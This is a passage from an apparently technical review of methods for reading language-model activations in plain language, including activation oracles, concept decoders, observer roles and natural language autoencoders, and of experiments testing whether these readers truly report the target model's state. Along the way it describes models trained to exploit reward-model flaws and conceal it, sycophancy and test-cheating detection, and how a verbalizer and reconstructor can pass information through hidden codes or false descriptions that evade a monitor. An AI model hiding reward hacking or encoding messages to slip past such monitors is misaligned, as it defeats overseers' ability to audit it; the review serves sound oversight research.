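For a stricter test, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people, then gave them text that named a person without stating the facts. In one version, the facts fit the names, so a name might suggest a country. The researchers shuffled the facts among the people in a second version and made up both the names and the facts in a third. The table gives the share of correct answers about a person's country.

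| Biographies | Text only | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the names | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled facts | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Made-up names and facts | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the reader's answers still matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, because the reader was mostly guessing from the names. The first row alone therefore doesn't show that the reader detected what the target had learned.

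Li and colleagues also reversed the test by teaching made-up facts to the reader but not to the target. A faithful reader would have had none of these facts to report, but this one gave them in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question. Some of these answers may have been correct by chance, since each question had at most ten possible answers. Still, the average was 27%, no lower than the 24% in a similar test where both models had learned the facts.

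The reader may not be the only cause of the low scores. In that similar test, linear probes on the target's activations averaged only 25%. The target may not retrieve a person's favorite food until a question requires it, in which case the activations for the person's name contain little information about the food.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts and their own targets. Accuracy rose from about 5% for untrained readers to about 14% for fully trained oracles on open models, and was 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but they are evidence that the oracles get some information from the target's weights that isn't in the text.

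### The parallel with a human simulator

Both LatentQA's labels and the oracles' training labels depend only on the text x that the target processed. If z stands for the activations, the reader with the lowest cross-entropy loss is therefore:

q(t | z) = Σ_x p(t | x) p(x | z)

A model trained to read another model's activations can answer a question by working out which texts could have produced the activations and answering from those texts. A human simulator works similarly, since it uses only the observations in the latent state. A reader that translated the target's state could produce the same answers in training, so the loss doesn't favor either method. However, the 600,000 examples about nearby tokens directly train the reader to recover text.

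The parallel fails at the second step. A human simulator predicts what a describer would say, including the describer's mistakes, whereas this reader answers from its own knowledge. Its training doesn't reward false answers that a person would believe. Its failure is more like that of the vision-language model that counted two legs on a three-legged ostrich.

The observations also leave out less than the vault's video. Two different worlds can look the same on camera, but a language model's activations depend only on its weights and input. An observer who has the text lacks only the target's knowledge and the results of its computation. The reader usually starts as a copy of the target, so its own knowledge is a good substitute for the target's. People may not notice this substitution until someone changes what the target knows.

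This also limits what better labels could do. If all the training activations come from one fixed target model, even a perfect label for that model's internal state is a function of the text, so a reader could in principle learn to compute that function without translating the activations.

### Same words, different states

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, 2026) tested whether an oracle's answers change when the target model's state changes but the words stay the same. They gave the target model reasoning problems, some of which lacked a necessary fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They then gave an oracle the target's activations from neutral phrases like "That means we only need to" and asked whether the target was missing information.

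| Problem | Words at the tested point | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The target's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The target's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete problem | 57% |

The first and third rows use identical words, and the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. It never correctly identified what was missing. However, the choice of words could partly explain this result, because a neutral phrase may carry little trace of the problem.

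In another test, the researchers edited a target model's earlier reasoning so that the model reconsidered its work for a different reason, but left the words at the tested point unchanged. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it repeated a keyword from just before that point. The researchers also asked about facts that Chinese models conceal. An oracle given no activations did as well as or better than one given them, because it had already learned the facts.

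The oracles did better when given a list of options. Across 15 questions, they chose the right reason for a change in reasoning 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the same words.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) respond in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that some tests underestimate the oracles. On one test of whether a target was flattering the user, an oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 50%, but its AUROC was 0.83. A bias toward "No" can't fully explain the earlier results, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUROC on a flattery test and got only 0.55 to 0.60. Bauer and colleagues also asked an oracle to explain why a target was about to change course. Its score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with activations from the last token to 2.10 with activations from the last 50, which was higher than the score of a model given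 the full text.

### More varied questions

Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did best when trained on all three kinds of question in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. Adding the questions about nearby tokens helped on most tests even when the total number of examples stayed the same. So training a reader to recover text doesn't prevent it from learning other things.

Bauer and colleagues think that LatentQA's questions encourage guessing, because the activations often don't contain the answers. They had a language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on it. On a set of tests where guessing scores 0, training on these questions instead of LatentQA's raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Using activations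 from several layers and making other changes raised it to 0.435.

The new labels depend on what the target writes next, so they contain information about the target itself. But a reader with nearly the same weights could recover the first part of the text and continue it much as the target would.

### Answers through a small set of concepts

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, restrict what the reader receives. An encoder turns the activations for each token into a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions from those lists. For an activation vector a, the encoder computes:

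a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

The matrix W_enc scores 32,768 concepts, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb turns the result back into a vector for the decoder. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its choice of concepts can't be fitted to a particular answer.

The researchers first train the encoder and decoder together on ordinary web text. The target processes 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the activations for the last 16, and the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. They keep only conversations in which the target's answers to several questions consistently reveal the assumption, so the labels are based on the target's behavior instead of just its prompt.

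With enough training, the system matched a LatentQA reader on new questions about users. Huang and colleagues also tested it on prompts that trick the target into giving dangerous instructions. When the request was disguised as part of a dream, the system identified the harmful action half the time. The other methods, which included asking the target about a transcript, did so less than 30% of the time. On another type of trick, removing the restriction to 16 concepts more than tripled the system's success rate, so those concepts had left out useful information.

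People can check an answer against the active concepts. About half of the decoder's answers about why the target refused harmful requests mentioned legal liability, and a concept related to legal matters was active in 48 of 50 cases. This isn't strong evidence about why the target refused, since a request for bomb-making instructions could activate such a concept simply because bombs are illegal. The decoder's explanation of why the target ranks 9.11 above 9.9 has better support. Its answers often mentioned dates, and earlier researchers had corrected this error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

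Even sixteen concepts per token may convey much of a passage's text, and some concepts stand for particular words, such as the name "Jeff". *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a design that makes text recovery an explicit step. One model reconstructs the text without receiving the question, and another answers from the reconstruction alone. A person can then read the text the answer was based on, though the answer also draws on the second model's knowledge.

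### Training the target to report on itself

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) presents a reader that shares the target's weights and has access to its full computation. Training adds an "observer" role to the target model, which answers questions about what the model did or will do. The labels come partly from the model's actual responses, which the observer doesn't receive. On five tests of behavior such as flattery and cheating on coding tasks, the average AUROC was:

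| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer role in the target | 0.907 |
| Stronger outside model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Two outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The activation oracle did worse than a model that only read the text. In the last row, the observer seems to benefit from access to the target's internals. But those two models also did worse than the outside model without such training, so they may have struggled with the task for other reasons.

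### Controls for a claim of translation

A reader's correct answers support a claim that it translates the target's state only if simpler explanations fail. The experiments above suggest five controls:

1. Give the original text to a model at least as capable as the reader, and ask it the same questions. The reader should do better.
2. Run the reader without activations, or with activations from an unrelated text. If its answers stay the same, they come from its own knowledge.
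3. Keep the text fixed and change the target. This is the language-model version of the same-picture test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a test with readers trained by reconstruction, meaning that a second model must be able to rebuild the activations from their descriptions. The same text in three copies with different secret words led to three different answers, which text recovery can't explain.
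4. Use facts that only the target knows and facts that only the reader knows. Li and colleagues suggest events that occurred after one model's training data ends, and inputs to which the two models respond differently.
5. Check with a probe that the information is present, then alter the activations to see whether both the target's behavior and the reader's answer change. The probe is necessary because a concept can be present in the activations and still go unreported, as Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*.

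The tests should also include cases where the target model is wrong. When an activation oracle is trained to say whether a statement is true, the label is the correct answer even if the target would get it wrong. Like a narrator's labels, these labels reward the oracle for correcting the target. To check for this, a developer could train a false belief into a copy of the target and see whether the oracle reports that belief.

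## Descriptions trained to let a second model rebuild the activation

A reader trained on known answers can learn only from questions that somebody could answer. The main alternative is to reward a description for how well a second model can rebuild the latent state from it. This needs no labels, because developers can compare the rebuilt state with the original. It also seems to remove the human describer's influence, since the score doesn't depend on what any person would have written.

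### Forecasting from answers alone

Krakovna, Varma and Kumar (2022) proposed an early version of this idea in *ELK contest submission*, their entry to the Alignment Research Center's contest. Their model has two parts. The first encodes the beginning of a video and answers questions about it in ordinary language. The second has to forecast the rest of the video using only the answers to questions it asks the first. They call this restriction a knowledge bottleneck.

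Suppose a robber's screen hides an empty pedestal and will rip an hour later. A direct translator would mention the screen in its answers, which would help the second part forecast the rip, whereas a human simulator would describe a quiet room and the forecast would miss the rip. So the direct translator gets a lower loss, as long as some training videos are hard to forecast without information that people wouldn't notice. The answering part also trains on questions that people have labeled, to keep its language ordinary.

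Krakovna and colleagues saw two ways around the bottleneck. The answers could contain hidden messages, or the forecasting part could ask what the input was and do all the work itself. They suggested penalizing long or unpredictable answers, as well as questions and answers that don't look human.

The Alignment Research Center received many entries that rewarded a text head for being useful to another model, most often by helping that model guess the predictor's activations. Such a text head could hide messages in its wording or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Suppose there are 100 independent yes-or-no questions of this kind, and the true answer is "no" 90% of the time. True answers would carry about 0.47 bits each, or 47 bits in total. Answers chosen as a code could carry 100 bits, so a reward for information would favor the code.

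Some entrants blocked this by limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. The center's harder counterexample is a text head that describes a complete, consistent world that fits the video, and encodes its message in its choice of world. For example, it could make up events on the dark side of the moon. Developers could avoid such irrelevant questions, but the video also leaves open whether anyone tampered with the camera, so the head could use its answer to that question as part of the code. The center considered the claim that a model could do this efficiently a substantial extra assumption, and it awarded prizes to entries that only this counterexample defeated, including the knowledge bottleneck.

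### How a natural language autoencoder works

Four years later, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied the idea to large language models at Anthropic. The target model plays the part of the predictor, and the latent state is a single activation vector h, taken from one layer while the target processes one token. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) adds two more models, both based on copies of the target:

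- The *verbalizer* is the text head. It receives h in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description z, at most a few hundred tokens long.
- The *reconstructor* contains only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z, without the original text, and outputs an estimate ĥ(z) of the activation.

The researchers scale every activation to length 1 and train both models to lower the average squared error:

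L = E‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

A reconstructor that always outputs the average would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If outputting the average gives an error of 0.50 and reconstructing from descriptions gives an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer affects the reconstruction error only through the words it samples, so it learns through reinforcement. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with lower error more likely.

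This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable English. In a first training stage, before reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and lists the four or five features a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activation from the list. In some early runs without this stage, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose.

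The researchers also use a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that the penalty grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the first stage. This discourages descriptions that only the reconstructor could understand.

The first stage typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

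### What the descriptions revealed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and shifted the target's activation in the direction of the difference:

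Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

Because the edit contained the word "mouse", it may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Shifting the activation to match a description in which even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded" made odd answers much more common. A random shift had a smaller effect, but the model's behavior in this setup depended heavily on small details of the prompt.

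NLAs also helped with an audit. An AI agent had to find the cause of strange habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Others had trained this model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and hide that it was doing so. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals.

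In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the team to suspect that some training examples had translated prompts but untranslated responses, and they later found such examples.

Most of these results don't show that the descriptions contain more than a capable model could infer from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on the benchmarks they used to track training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a more demanding test by asking Qwen3-8B, an open model, to guess the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, it guessed better from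 an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen3-8B did not report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so a stronger model had less need for the descriptions.

### How often the descriptions are false

Many individual claims in the descriptions are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check claims about the text that the target had processed. For Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about particular people or things, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most false claims were related to the text. For example, one passage about Korean historical records led to a description that named a chronicle the passage never mentioned.

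The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. This is surprising because deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one. The difference was noisy, so it may have given the verbalizer only a weak training signal against any particular false claim.

These percentages cover only claims that a person can check against the text. No comparable figure exists for claims about what the target planned or suspected, which are the claims an auditor most wants to rely on.

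### Starting from false descriptions

In 2026, another group of researchers tested how much an NLA depends on what Claude writes for the first training stage. They used Anthropic's published code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and changed only Claude's instructions.

In one experiment, researchers ended each of Claude's descriptions with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add it every time, but the sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. The researchers then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions, for instance by comparing a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps only 0.6% did. This is probably because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and praise for Carthage takes up space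 without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another.

In one experiment, Claude had to write descriptions that were related to the text but false. For a passage about Latin American textile art, for example, it wrote that the craft originated in Portuguese fishing villages. A language model then judged what share of the trained NLA's claims fit the text.

| Descriptions in the first stage | Plausible claims after the first stage | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | Final FVE |
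|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's usual ones | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Deliberately false ones | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The NLA that started from falsehoods reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, but 99.3% of its claims remained implausible. Reinforcement learning improved the normal NLA's reconstructions but made its claims less truthful.

The researchers tested one small, fairly old model and used 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as in Anthropic's configuration. The Opus 4.6 NLA makes far more true claims, so the 99.3% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for larger systems. But that NLA's FVE was only 0.61, lower than either score in the table, which is further evidence that FVE is a poor measure of truth.

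Part of the explanation may be that the false descriptions weren't entirely false. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when told to make everything up. An NLA trained on only the final paragraph of each description, which deals with that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The falsehoods could also be informative. If the descriptions tend to mention Portuguese fishing villages when the text is about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor can learn the connection.

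### Why reconstruction doesn't require truth

Take any verbalizer and reconstructor, and let σ be a rule that swaps descriptions in a reversible way. For instance, it might exchange "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond is gone" wherever they occur. Apply σ to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo the swap before it reads:

ĥ_new(σ(z)) = ĥ(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = ĥ(z)

The new pair rebuilds every activation exactly as well as the old pair, so its loss is the same. If the old descriptions were true, the new ones describe a theft whenever the diamond is safe. Training for reconstruction rewards descriptions that carry information about the activation, whether or not they use words in their ordinary sense.

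A claim can also be false without being part of a code. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description of a state as active on words like "sorry", followed by the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be enough to identify the activation. If the claim about softening bad news doesn't affect the reconstruction, the score would be the same without it. A false explanation of the state's purpose would score as well as the true one if it brought the reconstruction equally close to the target.

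Dingeto (2026) found experimental evidence for both problems in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. He trained small NLAs on stories and marketplace scenes made from templates, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the two models developed a private code, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A separately trained reconstructor exposed the codes. When it replaced the original, the share of claims in the coded parts of the descriptions that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their influence.

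A released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B seemed to have the other problem. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction. The test probably missed some claims that mattered, but the reconstruction clearly depended mostly on the general topic.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found a similar pattern in a released NLA. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstructor matched an activation to its own description rather than to one from another conversation. When the alternative was the same description with one claim falsified, it matched the activation to the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from guessing. The test may underestimate the reconstructor somewhat, because it assumes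 that the original description is true, and the details are often wrong.

Two studies looked for private codes in larger NLAs by rewording the descriptions. Denamganaï found that this barely affected the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw only small losses when they paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French. These tests make it unlikely that much information was hidden in the choice or order of words, but they can't rule out a code that uses whole statements. "The diamond is safe" has the same meaning in French, so a reconstructor that had learned to treat that statement as meaning a theft could still do so after translation. Dingeto's separate reconstructor is a better test for that kind of code.

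### How the describer returns

If reconstruction allows any reversible code, it can't explain why NLAs write mostly ordinary English about the right topic. The first training stage explains much of this. Its labels come from a describer, Claude, which reads the text but has no access to the activation. Cross-entropy on those labels rewards the verbalizer for predicting what Claude would write about passages that produce such an activation.

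The KL penalty then carries this influence into reinforcement learning. Let q₀(z | h) be the probability of a description after the first stage, and β the weight of the penalty. If the reconstructor stays fixed and the reward is the negative squared error, the verbalizer with the best total score is:

q(z | h) = q₀(z | h) · exp(−‖h − ĥ(z)‖² / β) / C(h)

Here C(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first factor depends on what Claude would write, and the second depends on how well the description reconstructs the activation. If a true and a false description reconstruct it equally well, the second factor is the same for both, so their relative probabilities don't change from the first stage.

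Actual training is messier because the reconstructor also keeps learning, but the formula still fits the experiments with Qwen2.5-7B. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence about Carthage because that sentence used tokens that could have improved the reconstruction. The incentive to remove falsehoods was much weaker when the reconstructor had learned to use them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions deliberately lead Claude by asking it to imagine what a model is thinking, and that this introduces unknown biases. They used mainly ordinary text instead of conversations for this stage, hoping that Claude would speculate less about an assistant's motives, but they didn't study the effect carefully.

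An NLA's verbalizer isn't simply a human simulator, because reinforcement learning can add information that Claude could not have supplied. The hidden motive in the audit is probably an example. The NLA's training text contained nothing about the invented research on reward models that the target had learned from, yet the descriptions sometimes named it. (The verbalizer started as a copy of that target, so it may have contributed some of this knowledge itself.)

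### The case for using NLAs anyway

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim their objective guarantees true descriptions. They recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes, giving more weight to claims that appear at several tokens, and confirming important findings by other methods. Claims that recurred across nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

They also see an advantage over readers that answer questions. Asking whether the target thinks the user is Russian already suggests an answer, and the reader may repeat it. An NLA gets no such hint and can mention things nobody thought to ask about. The researchers speculate that it may also be honest about a target that would lie if questioned, because the reward depends on the activation and not on what the target would say.

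This is a good defense of NLAs as a source of leads. A lead that is right a quarter of the time can be useful if it takes an afternoon to check, as with the mismatched training examples. Šekrst and Geld object that independent checks are hardest to find where auditors need them most. Researchers usually know the truth about a hidden goal only if they planted it themselves.

For example, Anthropic reports that descriptions indicated suspicion of being tested on 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of the real conversations it examined. The measure also fell, as expected, when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that an internal state that only tracks artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would show the same pattern.

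### Adding a reward for truth

More reinforcement learning does not reliably improve the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their measures improved greatly over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less useful for dating books and identifying how the target had solved a math problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

Dingeto changes the target model instead. It trains small additional outputs together with the target to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the template scenes, the private codes disappeared and new verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. With a pretrained model of 160 million parameters, they did so only 44% to 46% of the time, up from near zero without the change. Developers have to choose the facts in advance and be able to compute them for the training text.

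Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims. Claude Opus 4.8 read the passage and several ways the target might continue it, then scored each description's accuracy. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims but became vague and hedged. Using it only for a final 50 steps made the checkable claims substantially more accurate with little increase in vagueness, although the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations. Because Claude receives only text, it is instructed to ignore claims about the target's inner state, so the reward does not penalize false claims of this kind.
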